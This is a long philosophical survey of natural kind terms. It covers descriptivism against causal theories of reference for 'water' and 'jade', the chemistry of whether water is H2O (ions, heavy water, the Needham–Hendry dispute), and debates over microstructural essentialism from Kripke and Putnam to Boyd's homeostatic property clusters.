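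The two Oscars share a primary intension, so Chalmers can use it as their narrow content. Burge complained that Putnam's summary made "water" work like "here", but Chalmers denies that the primary intension does this. He can agree that when an English speaker lands on Twin Earth and points at a stream, her word "water" still refers to H2O, because she has spent her life with H2O.

Nimtz (2004), in *Two-Dimensionalism and Natural Kind Terms*, calls Jackson and Chalmers "neo-descriptivists", but the label fits Jackson better. Chalmers thinks we can approximate the primary intension of "water" as the dominant clear, drinkable liquid that the speaker is acquainted with, but he expects counterexamples to any such description. For him, the primary intension consists in what it would be rational for a speaker to conclude about water, given full information about each scenario.

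### One rule for water and jade

A descriptivist can cover both "water" and "jade" by turning Putnam's fallback rule into the conditional description "whatever has the common structure of our samples, if there is one, and otherwise whatever has the familiar surface properties". The first part makes "water" true of H2O and not of XYZ. The second part makes "jade" true of both minerals, since the samples of 1863 had no single structure. A speaker in 1700 could have followed this rule without knowing any chemistry.

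The rule is too generous to look-alikes, however. It would at once admit a third mineral that passed for jade, which Putnam's treatment at first excludes, and a third watery liquid on an Earth with mixed lakes. To match Putnam's verdicts, the description needs another condition:

- If nearly all the samples share one structure, the word applies to whatever has that structure.
- If the samples divide among a few structures, each of them common, the word applies to whatever has any of these.
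- If the samples have no important structures of either sort, the word applies to whatever has the surface properties.

Under the second condition, "jade" applies to jadeite and nephrite but not to the newcomer. The descriptivist still has to say how many structures count as a few and which level of structure matters, because the two minerals share a structure at a coarser level.

The rule can also give different results at different dates. In 1600 the European samples were jadeite, so "jade" was true only of jadeite. The first nephrite carvings that Europeans called jade were therefore not jade. By 1863 they were, because people had added so many nephrite carvings to the samples. Devitt would say of a similar change that later groundings had altered the reference.

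The rule does not fit the Chinese word yù. The most prized yù was nephrite, but in its broad sense the word also covered agate, turquoise and eventually fei cui. A descriptivist can say that Chinese speakers went by carving and polish from the start, just as English speakers go by colour for "ruby". The description can reasonably vary from word to word, since people plainly use words differently. But if the descriptivist writes each description only after seeing how speakers reacted to a new stone, he has predicted nothing. To test his account, he would have to find out beforehand how speakers would classify stones they had not seen.

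### Ignorance and error

Kripke's main objection to descriptivism is that people refer to things they cannot describe correctly. Someone who knows only that Cicero was a famous Roman, which is true of many people, can still use the name to refer to him. Soames calls this incomplete information, and it is just as common with kinds. He himself uses the words "bauxite", "tungsten" and "wildebeest" without being able to give a description that singles out any of these kinds.

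Other speakers have a description that fits the wrong thing. Most people who have heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano think he was the first to formulate the standard axioms of arithmetic. Peano published them, but he credited Richard Dedekind with formulating them. If the description fixed the reference, these people would refer to Dedekind when they said "Peano", and their claim about the axioms would be true. In fact they are talking about Peano and are mistaken about him.

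A third problem is that descriptions can depend on one another. Suppose all someone knows of Cicero is that he denounced Catiline, and all she knows of Catiline is that Cicero denounced him. She could use either description to identify one man if she already knew whom the other name referred to, but from the two together she knows only that some Roman orator denounced some Roman senator.

Causal descriptivists reply that ignorant speakers rely on other people. For someone who knows nothing else about tungsten, it may be the metal that the people she learned the word from call "tungsten". Chalmers and Jackson give the example of the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. His wife might have known only that it was the object he was looking for. She could still work out what the name referred to if she had enough information,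 which would have to include facts about her husband's intentions.

Chalmers concludes that a speaker needs no identifying belief, only the ability to work out the reference when given the relevant facts. This answers the argument from ignorance well, but it doesn't provide what earlier descriptivists had hoped for, a description that every competent speaker knows. The Le Verriers attach different primary intensions to the same name, and Chalmers accepts that a primary intension is not always part of a word's meaning in the shared language.

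### Is the description doing any work?

Soames thinks causal descriptivists have the explanation backwards. A thoughtful speaker may believe that "Peano" refers to whoever it referred to when her teachers used it. Her belief is true, but it isn't why she refers to Peano. The description fits him only because something else has already connected her use of the name to him. Soames objects that descriptivists use the causal theory to find out what a word refers to, then write a description to match.

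Lewis's phrase "the place I have heard of under" a name faces the same objection, because nobody has heard of a place under a name unless the name already referred to it. His other suggestion, the causal source of the present use, avoids this circularity. But any use of a word has many causes, including the speaker's teachers, and Lewis leaves the causal theorists to say which one fixes the word's reference.

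Descriptivists can ask in return why one causal relation rather than another should amount to reference. If it does because speakers treat it as the one that matters, for instance by withdrawing a claim when they learn that a name came from somewhere else, then something about the speakers selects the relation after all. Soames replies that speakers need not know the history of how a word came to refer to a thing. They do know that people generally inherit words from one another, but this is knowledge about communication, not a description specific to "Peano".

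Soames's reply is convincing for names, but less so for words for stones. People go by colour with "ruby" but not with "topaz". Both words passed from speaker to speaker in the same way, so the chains alone don't explain the difference. How people were disposed to use each word must help to explain it, whether or not we call that disposition a description.

Raatikainen objects that a description such as "many call it 'water'" is useless to whoever first names the stuff, since nobody calls it anything yet. A descriptivist can reply that the first speaker used a different description from later speakers. Raatikainen also imagines that a catastrophe destroys the Earth and the survivors live on a space station, where they get their water from asteroid ice. Water no longer fills any lakes around them, but their word need not have changed its meaning. A description that mentioned the lakes their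 ancestors knew would still pick out the right liquid, though their descendants might forget there had ever been lakes.

Soames also objects that Jackson's argument requires speakers to give the right answer in every possible case, whereas Kripke could refute a proposed description with one clear case in which it gave the wrong answer. Some cases are unclear, and one example may be the name "Madagascar". On the usual account, newcomers to Africa picked up the name from local people who used it for part of the mainland. The newcomers intended to follow local usage but also to refer to the big island offshore, which eventually became the referent. Competent speakers may well disagree about what the name referred to before then.

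Even if speakers agreed about every case, Jackson would have to combine their answers into a description without using other names or kind terms whose reference also needed explaining. A description of water that mentions rain doesn't help if the description of rain mentions water. Soames says that nobody has shown how to avoid this circularity for all such words at once. He can fairly ask Jackson to show this, since Jackson claims that a complete description exists. Chalmers needs only the weaker claim that someone given a full account of a scenario, without names or natural kind terms, could work out what is water there.

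### "Necessarily" and "believes"

The word "actually" solved the problem about what might have been, but Soames argues that it causes a problem in sentences about belief. Suppose history had gone slightly differently and a man called Bill had grown up beside a lake of H2O. Bill would have believed that water is wet. But he need not have believed that the liquid that actually fills our lakes is wet, because "actually", when we use it, refers to the real world, and Bill need not have any opinion about what fills the lakes in a world other than his own. The sentence "Bill would have believed that water is wet" can therefore be true when the version with the description is false, so "water" does not mean the same as the description.

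Descriptivists could use a device David Kaplan invented, which lets a description select a thing but includes only the thing itself in the sentence's content. Bill's belief would then simply be about H2O. But "water is H2O" would have the same content as "water is water", and philosophers had adopted descriptivism largely to explain how such sentences can be informative.

Chalmers answers that he never treated "water" as short for a description containing "actually". On his account, "necessarily" concerns a sentence's secondary intension, while "it is a priori that" concerns its primary intension. Belief reports involve both. Bill believes that water is wet if he has a belief with the same secondary intension as "water is wet" and a suitable primary intension. He meets both conditions, because his belief is about H2O and he thinks of it in a suitable way. Twin Oscar's belief is about XYZ,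 so he does not believe that water is wet. This result agrees with Burge's view that the twins have different thoughts.

Soames's argument therefore defeats the theory that "water" abbreviates a rigid description, but not Chalmers's theory. Chalmers still has to say which primary intensions are suitable, and he lets the answer vary with context. That is plausible, since we are often flexible in reporting what people believe, but it makes his theory harder to test.

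### Could speakers know the verdicts in advance?

In 1999 Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker attacked the claim that speakers know a priori how their words would apply in each scenario. In the first of two objections that Chalmers reports, they ask what stays the same about the word "water" from one scenario to another. If only the spelling does, the word could refer to anything, and if the reference does, it always refers to H2O. Chalmers replies that he is asking what we, using our own word, should conclude if our world turned out to be like a given scenario. The objection does not arise, because his question is not about what people in that scenario would mean by the word. We can ask it even about a world with no speakers.

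The other objection is harder to answer. A modern chemist who learned that the lakes had always held XYZ could conclude, without further investigation, that water was XYZ. But her reasoning may depend on things she learned from experience, such as how often a substance's composition explains its behaviour, in which case her conclusion is not a priori.

Chalmers and Jackson reply that we can add any such background to the description of the scenario. Once the description contains all the relevant evidence, we need no further evidence to draw the conclusion from it. They compare this to the kind of example Edmund Gettier introduced. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers need no experiment or definition of knowledge to judge that Smith's belief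 is true and justified but isn't knowledge.

*Blocking the A Priori Passage* objects that to get from facts about molecules to facts about water, a thinker must already have principles connecting the two. It argues that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these principles without making their position trivial.

Even if adding the background to the scenario leaves a well-informed speaker with nothing more to find out, more than one conclusion might still be reasonable. Wilson's islanders called aeroplanes birds if they first saw one in flight but not if they first saw one on the ground. If fully informed islanders would still differ in this way, the primary intension of their word does not determine whether it applies to aeroplanes. Chalmers and Jackson allow for something like this when they say that some concepts may lose determinate application in situations very different from what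 we had assumed. The discovery that jade was two minerals was much less strange, but LaPorte would still expect earlier usage to leave some cases undecided. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, propose a form of descriptivism that gives relevant future theorists a role. That might decide such cases, but it would make the extension of "jade" in 1800 depend on what mineralogists did later.

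Chalmers adds that his table would still be useful if the verdicts turned out to depend on experience. It would show what speakers should conclude in each scenario, but he would lose the link between primary intensions and what people can know a priori.

### When both sides give the same extensions

Both sides can agree that Oscar's word was true of H2O, that his twin's was true of XYZ, that "jade" is true of two minerals, and that descriptive information matters. Soames thinks that understanding "water" involves knowing that people take it to be clear, drinkable and found in lakes and rivers. This information affects what a speaker conveys by saying that water is H2O, but on his view it isn't part of what the word contributes to the sentence's content. Chalmers puts similar information into the primary intension and counts it as a kind of content. He doesn't think much depends on which of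 these we call "meaning".

The more important disagreement is about what makes a word refer to one thing and not another. Suppose a carver whose community has only ever handled jadeite and nephrite would still call a third mineral "jade" after learning all the chemistry and thinking carefully. On Chalmers's view, that is strong evidence that her word already applied to the third mineral. A causal theorist can say that she would be extending the word, because none of the samples it came from had the third mineral's structure. If she wanted to know what she had been calling "jade" all along, Chalmers would have her consider how she would classify stones she has never seen, while a causal theorist would have her find out what those original samples were.

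## Is water really H2O?

If the original samples determine what "water" refers to, the word's extension depends on what those samples contained, which philosophers usually say was H2O. Chemistry World's *Obvious answers with complex interpretations* explains that critics of this answer accept the chemistry but disagree about how to interpret the sentence "water is H2O". On the simplest interpretation, a body of water is a collection of H2O molecules and nothing else. In 1975, Putnam described the extension of "water" this way, as all wholes consisting of H2O molecules, which taken literally excludes every glass of water, even pure water.

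### What is in a glass of pure water?

In liquid water, a few molecules are always passing a hydrogen nucleus to a neighbour. This produces two ions (electrically charged particles), hydronium and hydroxide, which later recombine:

2H2O ⇌ H3O⁺ + OH⁻

A litre of water at 25 °C weighs about 997 grams. A mole of water, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, weighs 18 grams, so the litre contains about 55 moles. It also contains about 10⁻⁷ moles of hydronium, or one hydronium ion for every 550 million water molecules. That is still about 6 × 10¹⁶ ions. Purification cannot eliminate them, because the remaining water molecules soon produce more.

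The molecules also attract one another. Each has a slight positive charge on its hydrogen atoms and a slight negative charge on its oxygen atom, so the hydrogen of one molecule is attracted to the oxygen of the next. This attraction is called a hydrogen bond. Hydrogen bonds keep water liquid at room temperature, whereas hydrogen sulphide, whose molecules are of similar size, is a gas. In 1957 Henry Frank and Wen-Yang Wen described liquid water as "flickering clusters" of bonded molecules, a phrase quoted in Water Structure and Science's *Low density icosahedral (H2O)280 cluster*.

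Chemists still disagree about how to describe these groups. According to the ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble, the earliest models treated water as tiny icebergs in an otherwise normal liquid, and researchers have since argued over whether it is a mixture or a continuum. The X-ray measurements in *Water is more homogeneous than expected* (2019) support a single fluctuating network. On average, each molecule donates 1.74 hydrogen bonds and accepts the same number, for a total of about 3.5 out of a possible four. Other researchers have interpreted their data as showing two local arrangements that constantly change into each other. Even if they are right, water differs from jade, because a piece of nephrite stays nephrite, whereas a molecule in the liquid would move between the two arrangements far too quickly for anyone to separate the liquid into two kinds.

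In natural water, roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, the heavy form. Most of this deuterium is in molecules with one ordinary hydrogen atom, and only about one molecule in 41 million has two deuterium atoms. Even so, molecules with two deuterium atoms outnumber the hydronium ions by more than ten to one. About one oxygen atom in 500 is the heavier isotope oxygen-18.

Heavy water made only of deuterium and oxygen melts at 3.8 °C, so at 2 °C it is solid while ordinary water is liquid. It is also about a tenth denser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry* describes heavy water as poisonous, while Hendry calls it mildly toxic but says it kills fish. Both attribute the harm to deuterium's slower reactions.

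### Two hydrogens to one oxygen

Chemists first used formulas to record the proportions in which elements combine, not how the atoms are arranged. On this reading, "water is H2O" means that water is the compound of hydrogen and oxygen in those proportions. The ions in water are consistent with this, because one hydronium ion and one hydroxide ion together contain the same atoms as two water molecules. The word "compound" is necessary because a flask of hydrogen and oxygen gas can have the same proportions without containing any water.

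Many substances cannot be identified by the proportions of their elements alone. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are both C2H6O, but ethanol boils at 78.4 °C and dimethyl ether at −24.9 °C, because their atoms are linked differently. Needham points out in *What is water?* (2000) that the proportions of hydrogen and oxygen in water do distinguish it from every other compound.

Heavy water has the same composition as ordinary water if one counts the atoms, but not if one weighs the elements. Ordinary water contains one part of hydrogen to eight parts of oxygen by weight. In heavy water the ratio is about one to four, because each deuterium atom weighs twice as much as an ordinary hydrogen atom. A chemist in 1800 who analysed heavy water by weight would probably have reported a new compound with twice the usual share of hydrogen. A modern chemist counts two atoms of hydrogen to one of oxygen in both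 liquids.

Chemists took decades to work out water's formula from the weights of hydrogen and oxygen that combine to form it. Dalton assumed that when only one compound of two elements was known, their atoms combined one to one, so he treated water as HO. If water is HO, the measured weight ratio of one part hydrogen to eight parts oxygen means that an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. If water is H2O, an oxygen atom weighs sixteen times as much. The two formulas fit the weights equally well. Two volumes of hydrogen gas combine with one of oxygen, which suggests H2O only if equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles, and Dalton rejected that assumption.

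In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), a study of chemistry from the 1760s to the 1860s, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang argues that the evidence available at the time did not settle these disputes and that chemists agreed too soon. He also thinks that scientists should leave the identity of water with H2O open even now. His history does not support this second claim by itself, because later chemists had evidence that Dalton's contemporaries lacked. The history also fits Putnam's account of reference quite well. A chemist who wrote HO and one who wrote H2O could disagree only if they were talking about the same liquid, so what they were talking about did not depend on which formula they accepted. The history counts more strongly against the simple story that people used the word "water" without knowing what it named until a single discovery revealed it.

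### Needham's macroscopic tests

Needham argues that microstructure is not what makes different samples the same substance. The philosopher Jaap van Brakel had stressed in 1986 that water contains many kinds of particle besides the H2O molecule, in proportions that change with temperature, pressure and whatever is dissolved in the water. According to Needham, chemists count this range of structures as one substance, rather than a family of related ones, because they go by macroscopic behaviour, meaning the behaviour of quantities large enough to have a temperature and a pressure.

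He takes two tests from the thermodynamics of Willard Gibbs. One is the phase rule, which relates the number of substances in a system, c, to the number of distinct phases, f, such as solid, liquid and vapour. When the system is in equilibrium and no reactions or other constraints complicate matters, the number of conditions that can vary independently is:

c − f + 2

For one substance in three phases, the result is 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so ice, liquid water and water vapour can exist together in equilibrium only at one temperature and one pressure, 0.01 °C and 4.58 millimetres of mercury. This is water's triple point, which international standards use to check purity. An experimenter can apply the test without knowing anything about molecules.

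The other test uses thermodynamic entropy, which rises when different substances mix, even if they do not react. In the simplest case, mixing a mole of one substance with a mole of another raises the entropy by 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant. The increase is the same however similar the two substances are, but it is zero if they are the same substance. The test therefore gives a yes or no answer to whether two samples are of the same kind.

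Needham and Putnam can both say that XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, isn't water, though they disagree about whether its structure or its behaviour is the reason. Needham finds it wholly implausible that a liquid could match water in all its systematic macroscopic behaviour and still have a radically different microstructure. On his view, XYZ would differ from water in some of this behaviour, perhaps in its triple point. Putnam can accept this, because he requires the liquids to be indistinguishable only at normal temperatures and pressures.

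The entropy test also implies that heavy water and ordinary water are different substances, because mixing them raises the entropy. Natural water contains both, so the water in every river is strictly a mixture of several substances. Needham notes that the heavier forms are too scarce to affect normal uses of the phase rule. This explains why nobody noticed the mixture, but it doesn't make river water a single substance.

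Hendry (2023), in *Structure, essence and existence in chemistry*, objects that the test draws non-chemical distinctions. Hydrogen molecules come in two forms, depending on whether the spins of their two nuclei are aligned or opposed. The forms count as different substances under the test, although they readily change into each other. Hendry concludes that the test detects differences of physical state, whether or not they are differences of substance. According to Hendry, Needham admits that his view would revise current chemistry.

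### What H2O molecules make

Hendry holds that water is what forms when H2O molecules come together and interact, rather than a mere collection of those molecules. He compares the molecules to the eggs in a cake, which are ingredients even though they do not survive the baking. Many of the H2O molecules do survive in water, but a sample of water can outlast any of them.

This makes the ions part of the water. Hendry argues that they are not impurities, because the electrical conductivity of pure water depends on them. If they were impurities, the conductivity that chemists measure would belong to a solution and not to water. Hendry calls water a good conductor, which is true only when it contains dissolved salts, but his argument requires only that pure water conduct a little, and it does. He also argues that the bonded groups, which resemble ice, must be water if freezing changes water's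 phase and not its substance.

Hendry's definition needs a restriction to exclude products that are obviously not water. The nuclei in a single H2O molecule might fuse into an atom of neon, which nobody would call water. Hendry excludes this case by requiring the elements hydrogen and oxygen to survive. A harder case is steam heated to several thousand degrees, where most of its molecules break up. The elements survive, and the hot gas is what H2O molecules produce under those conditions, but it is no longer mostly H2O. Hendry admits that he sets no minimum for how many molecules must remain intact, and that he might have to add one only to get the right answer.

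Hendry argues that molecular structure defines water, even though its boiling point and density are just as characteristic of it. The structure helps to explain the boiling point, but the boiling point does not explain the structure. Chemists also make water by making H2O molecules. And textbooks call water's boiling point anomalously high, explaining that it would be much lower without hydrogen bonds. If having that boiling point were part of being water, Hendry argues, it would make no sense to ask how water would behave without the bonds. Needham could reply that the textbooks are only comparing water with similar compounds, such as hydrogen sulphide. That would account for the word "anomalous", but not for the explanation, which seems to concern water under different conditions.

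Carl Hoefer and Genoveva Martí also defend the view that water has a microstructural essence, a structure that makes it the substance it is. They were replying in 2019 to Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss, who had argued that semantic externalism depends on such essences and that chemistry does not support them. Hoefer and Martí hold that the view, properly stated, is correct at least for non-living substances such as water and gold. Häggqvist (2022), in *No, water (still) doesn't have a microstructural essence*, replies that their defence fails. Any such defence has to choose how much detail the structure includes. A structure that includes the hydrogen-bonded groups fits the liquid but excludes steam, which lacks them. The bare H2O molecule fits ice, liquid and steam, but it also fits heavy water unless the structure specifies the isotope.

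### Ice, brine, heavy water and a single molecule

Needham and Hendry agree about the more familiar cases, but not about heavy water or the single molecule.

| Case | Needham | Hendry |
|---|---|---|
| Ice and steam | Water in other phases | Water in other phases |
| Salt water | Water mixed with salt | Water mixed with salt |
| Heavy water | A different substance | Water |
| One H2O molecule | Not water | Water |

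"Water" can mean either the liquid, which excludes ice, or the substance in any phase, as when people ask how much water there is on Mars. Around 1760 the chemist Joseph Black thought that melting was a chemical reaction in which ice combined with a heat fluid to produce a new substance, water. On his theory ice was not water in either sense. Later chemists corrected the theory, but people still use "water" in everyday speech for the liquid alone, because that use did not depend on it.

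The phase rule shows, without appeal to microstructure, that salt water contains two substances. For pure water in equilibrium with its vapour, 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so the temperature alone determines the vapour's pressure. For salt water with its vapour, 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, so the pressure also depends on how salty the water is. Needham gives a more awkward example, a solution of caustic soda, in which both the soda and the water supply hydroxide ions and nothing distinguishes the ions that belong to the water. This is a problem for anyone who wants to say whether each particle is part of the water. Hendry can still say that water went into the solution, but it is less clear how he should identify exactly which part of the solution is water now.

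The disagreement about heavy water is over how to classify isotopes. Hendry counts deuterium as hydrogen, so he considers heavy water a sort of water. Needham's entropy test distinguishes heavy water from ordinary water. Both men know heavy water's melting point, its reaction rates and its effects on fish, so further measurements are unlikely to resolve their disagreement. LaPorte's travellers to Deuterium Earth disagreed with the scientists at home in much the same way.

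Needham denies that a single H2O molecule is water, because it has no temperature or triple point and cannot quench thirst. Hendry replies that how much of the human body is water doesn't depend on whether that water displays any thermodynamic properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such properties apply only to things in equilibrium, and many bodies of water are far from it. These replies show that water need not always display its usual behaviour, but they do not show that one molecule is water. We could measure an amount of water by counting its molecules even if no single molecule were water, just as we can measure a crowd by counting people.

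### What philosophers need from the formula

The ions and hydrogen bonds in water hardly matter to the Twin Earth argument. Putnam needs H2O and XYZ to be different substances, and they are different by Hendry's definition, Needham's tests and the chemists' formula. He should not have described water as a collection of H2O molecules, but he can use Hendry's definition instead without changing the argument. Raatikainen likewise thinks that the externalist theory of reference is in less trouble than Häggqvist and Wikforss suppose.

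Needham poses a more serious challenge to Kripke's claim that water is necessarily H2O, though he does not have to deny it. He says that if water is necessarily H2O, then it is also necessarily densest at 4 °C and necessarily freezes at 0 °C under normal pressure. Necessity would then not set water's microstructure apart from these other properties. Hendry disagrees because he thinks that under different laws of nature, H2O molecules might form a liquid that looked and behaved quite differently but was still water. Chemists' explanations give him some support, but the chemical formula does not show which view is right, because it is the same on both.

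The chemistry most undermines the idea that speakers can leave the exact extension of "water" to chemists. In *Water is not H2O*, Weisberg (2006) argues against the coordination principle, his name for the underlying assumption that everyday kinds and scientific kinds match one to one. Chemists use their kind terms differently in different contexts, and when they need to be exact they use a much more elaborate vocabulary, in which no single term corresponds to the everyday word "water". Weisberg concludes that what water is depends on the context in which someone uses the word. Putnam had already conceded that the word's use varies with speakers' interests. But he still expected science to determine what counts as the same liquid once those interests were clear, and heavy water shows that scientific criteria can give two answers.

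Hendry defends "water is H2O" as a claim about chemistry, but he no longer bases it on the everyday word. He rejects the argument that chemists examined whatever people called "water" and found H2O, because chemists also had to clarify the concept. He even doubts that many everyday names for substances have extensions, since people use them in too many incompatible ways. That goes too far for "water", because a sailor's word in 1700 was true of rain and false of mercury, whatever else was unclear about it. But improving the formula to allow for ions would not show whether the sailor's word was also true of heavy water.

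## Must members of a kind share a hidden essence?

Microstructural essentialism is the view that belonging to a kind consists, necessarily, in having a certain microstructure. An essentialist about water holds that nothing without water's actual microstructure could have been water. Chemists could agree about everything in a glass of water and still disagree about this claim. Kripke and Putnam seemed to reach it by combining an account of how words refer with a result from chemistry. If the argument works, we can learn from a theory about words what water could and could not have been.

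### Can a theory of reference prove it?

Salmon, in *How Things Have to Be*, argues that it cannot. He defends an analysis he first published in 1981, which builds on work by Keith Donnellan. Haukioja (2014), in *On deriving essentialism from the theory of reference*, sets out the argument that Salmon attributes to Putnam in four steps:

1. Necessarily, something is a sample of water if and only if it is a sample of the substance that this is actually a sample of.
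2. This sample has the chemical structure H2O.
3. For two samples to be of one substance is for them to share a chemical structure.
4. So, necessarily, every sample of water has the chemical structure H2O.

The first step comes from Putnam's account of pointing at a glass of water, and the second comes from chemistry. The third comes from neither, and it implies that a substance has the same chemical structure in every possible situation, which is already an essentialist claim. Someone who thinks that this very liquid might have had another composition can accept Putnam's account of the word and all of the chemistry but reject the third step.

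Kripke's argument about identity also needs a premise like the third step. He argues that if "water" and "H2O" are both rigid, and water is H2O, then water is necessarily H2O. But chemists who examine samples find only that whatever is water is also H2O. That finding alone doesn't show that water and H2O are the same kind. Every creature with a heart also has a kidney, but having a heart is a different property from having a kidney.

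Salmon makes a similar point with an invented word, "earthliquid", which means the liquid that covers most of the Earth's surface. People had to discover by observation that water is earthliquid. But if methane had covered most of the Earth, methane would have been earthliquid and water would not. The rigidity of "water" therefore doesn't make "water is earthliquid" necessary, and we need a further reason to think that "water is H2O" is necessary.

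Putnam introduced the third step to compare a liquid in one possible situation with a liquid in another. He thought this required testing whether the two had the same important physical properties. Salmon replies that we don't need a test. When we ask what would have happened if Hubert Humphrey had won the 1968 election, we stipulate that we are talking about Humphrey. We can likewise stipulate that we are talking about this very liquid, and leave open what it would have been made of.

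Penelope Mackie and Scott Soames have tried to make the third step unnecessary. Mackie proposes a lesson in which the teacher says that "water" applies to whatever has the same basic chemical analysis as the sample. Soames imagines people introducing the word as a name for whatever has the properties that explain the samples' main features. Either way, the conclusion follows from the definition and the laboratory result alone.

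Salmon answers that these definitions give "water" a new meaning. He introduces the word "waterchemistry" for anything with the chemical composition that water actually has. Waterchemistry trivially contains two parts of hydrogen to one of oxygen. But an opponent of essentialism will say that all our water is waterchemistry and that some water might not have been. If we start using "water" to mean waterchemistry, we can no longer use the word to state this view, but we haven't refuted it.

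Haukioja also tries to do without the third step, by appealing to how people are disposed to use the word. Suppose researchers found that all bachelors, and nobody else, had a certain neural structure. We would still classify people in imagined situations by whether they were unmarried men, not by their neurons. But he thinks we apply "water", in every possible situation, to whatever has the hidden property that actually explains the familiar features of our samples. Chemists found that this property is being H2O. The philosopher need not assume anything about essences, because speakers already treat the hidden property as essential.

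Haukioja accepts that some readers will not consider this real essentialism. On his view, water has its structure whatever we say, but our habits make that structure count as essential. Salmon could object that this is waterchemistry again. The two would then disagree about how English speakers use "water", and neither would have shown what the liquid itself could have been. Haukioja's version is also more flexible than the traditional one, because he thinks speakers prefer a single hidden essence but will accept something as disunited as jade if that is all they find.

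### Does the theory of reference need essentialism?

In *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, Häggqvist and Wikforss (2018) make the opposite charge, that Kripke and Putnam's account of kind words fails unless what they call micro-essentialism is true. On this view, the members of a kind share a microstructure that explains their observable properties, and nothing could belong to the kind without it. They think this view is untenable, even in a "placeholder" version that assumes some essence without specifying it. They conclude that philosophers have lost their grounds for rejecting descriptivism.

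An earlier version of this challenge also used jade. In *Naming natural kinds*, Wikforss (2005) argued that Putnam's externalism relies on a conception of natural kind terms that cannot properly handle "air", "sand" and "jade", none of which names a natural kind. She thought an externalist must either keep this faulty conception or give up externalism.

Raatikainen replies that externalists need much less than micro-essentialism. Their view requires that two things can differ in kind, and words can differ in extension, when nobody at the time can detect the difference. It also requires that people can introduce a word, and refer with it, before they have a reliable test for what it applies to. The hidden difference might be in ancestry rather than microstructure, and the boundaries between kinds might be blurred.

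In one of his examples, the chemist De Lassone produced carbon monoxide in 1776 by heating zinc oxide with coke. It burned with a blue flame, so he took it for the gas we call hydrogen. If the name for that gas had applied to anything that burned in this way, he would have been right. We can say he was wrong without deciding what hydrogen would have been under other laws of nature.

Raatikainen's example of the African elephant is less helpful to him. Biologists long counted African elephants as one species, but genetic studies from around 2010 led them to recognise two, the bush elephant and the forest elephant, which are as distinct as the Asian elephant and the woolly mammoth. The case shows that animals can differ in kind without anyone knowing, but not that a word's extension follows the hidden difference, because "African elephant" applied to both species before the discovery and still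 does, much as "jade" applies to two different minerals.

Giving up microstructural essences does not bring descriptivism back either. Even if a loose cluster of properties unites a kind, as some descriptivists have thought, that cluster cannot be the description speakers have in mind if nobody has yet discovered most of it. Raatikainen's reply therefore succeeds against the charge that externalism requires micro-essentialism, but it makes "the same kind as these samples" less definite. Ancestry, composition and a cluster of properties may each give a different extension, and someone has to say which matters. Raatikainen is willing to follow John Dupré, who holds that a kind can depend on our interests and still be objective once we have settled what those interests are.

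### Putnam without Kripke's essences

Putnam came to hold a similar view. He wrote in the 1980s that the essence of water is a product of how we use the word, and that if a substance made of H20O10 molecules had similar enough properties in some possible situation, we would call it "water". But he still insisted that a scientist visiting Twin Earth should say that XYZ is not water. He thought composition mattered because it explains why different substances obey different laws.

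McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, argues that Putnam could no longer justify his verdict that XYZ is not water. Putnam's Twin Earth is part of the actual universe, so XYZ has to be physically possible. Yet scientists can derive water's viscosity, specific heat, transparency and many other properties from its molecular properties. The philosopher Erik Curiel infers that if a liquid with another composition had all the same properties, the quantum theory of chemistry would be wrong. A visitor to Twin Earth would then have lost her reason for thinking composition important, which she needs in order to deny that XYZ is water. McDowell thinks there might be no fact about what she should say.

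This argument works only if the two liquids behave alike in every way, but Putnam requires them to match only under normal conditions. A chemist could find differences under other conditions and explain them by composition, so the visitor would still have a reason to say that XYZ is not water.

McDowell's other, stronger argument is that scientists have no single general notion of being the same substance. In the theory of fluid flow, fluids with the same values for density, viscosity and similar quantities are the same fluid, whatever they are made of. That theory separates ice from liquid water, while chemists group them together. It is doubtful that anyone can define water in the physicists' theory of fundamental particles. Putnam knew that he needed "a notion of substance-identity, not a series of notions", but once he had made importance depend on interests, he had no way to choose among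 these notions.

Putnam wanted a single notion so that he could say that Aristotle, who thought water was an element, was talking about the same stuff as we are. McDowell doubts that even this is secure. He cites the historian G. E. R. Lloyd, who describes Aristotle's report of collecting the vapour from heated wine. The liquid would have been colourless and tasteless, with a little alcohol in it, and Aristotle called it water, as he did the vapour from sea water. Lloyd thinks it would be anachronistic to call this a mistake, because Aristotle had no notion of a chemically pure substance. But the liquid would still have been mostly H2O, and we call impure water "water" too. The example shows that Aristotle's word had no exact boundary, but it doesn't show that he was talking about something else.

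McDowell concludes that without Kripke's essences, externalists cannot guarantee that a scientific word keeps its reference when theories change. That is a loss for Putnam, who wanted a general answer to historians such as Kuhn. An externalist with more modest aims can give up the guarantee and examine each word's history to see which hidden differences its users cared about.

### Kinds that causes hold together

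A biologist can learn about all tigers by examining a few, which is hard to explain if the members of a species share no essence. Michael Devitt argues that something intrinsic to the animals, probably mostly genetic, must explain such generalisations. Richard Boyd offers another explanation by defining many kinds as homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. "Homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes processes that keep a body's condition steady, such as sweating and shivering to regulate temperature.

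In tigers, properties such as a striped coat, a heavy build, a habit of hunting alone and a pregnancy of a little over three months occur together far more often than chance would explain. On this account, no single property is essential, so an animal born without stripes can still be a tiger.

Several mechanisms keep producing this combination. Tigers breed with one another, which spreads their genes through the population. They don't breed with the leopards in the same forest, so the two combinations stay separate. Their embryos can develop only in certain ways, and life in the forest favours a similar coat and build in each generation. Boyd defines the kind by both the cluster and the mechanisms. Someone who has examined the teeth of twenty tigers can expect the next tiger's teeth to be similar, because the same mechanisms produced them.

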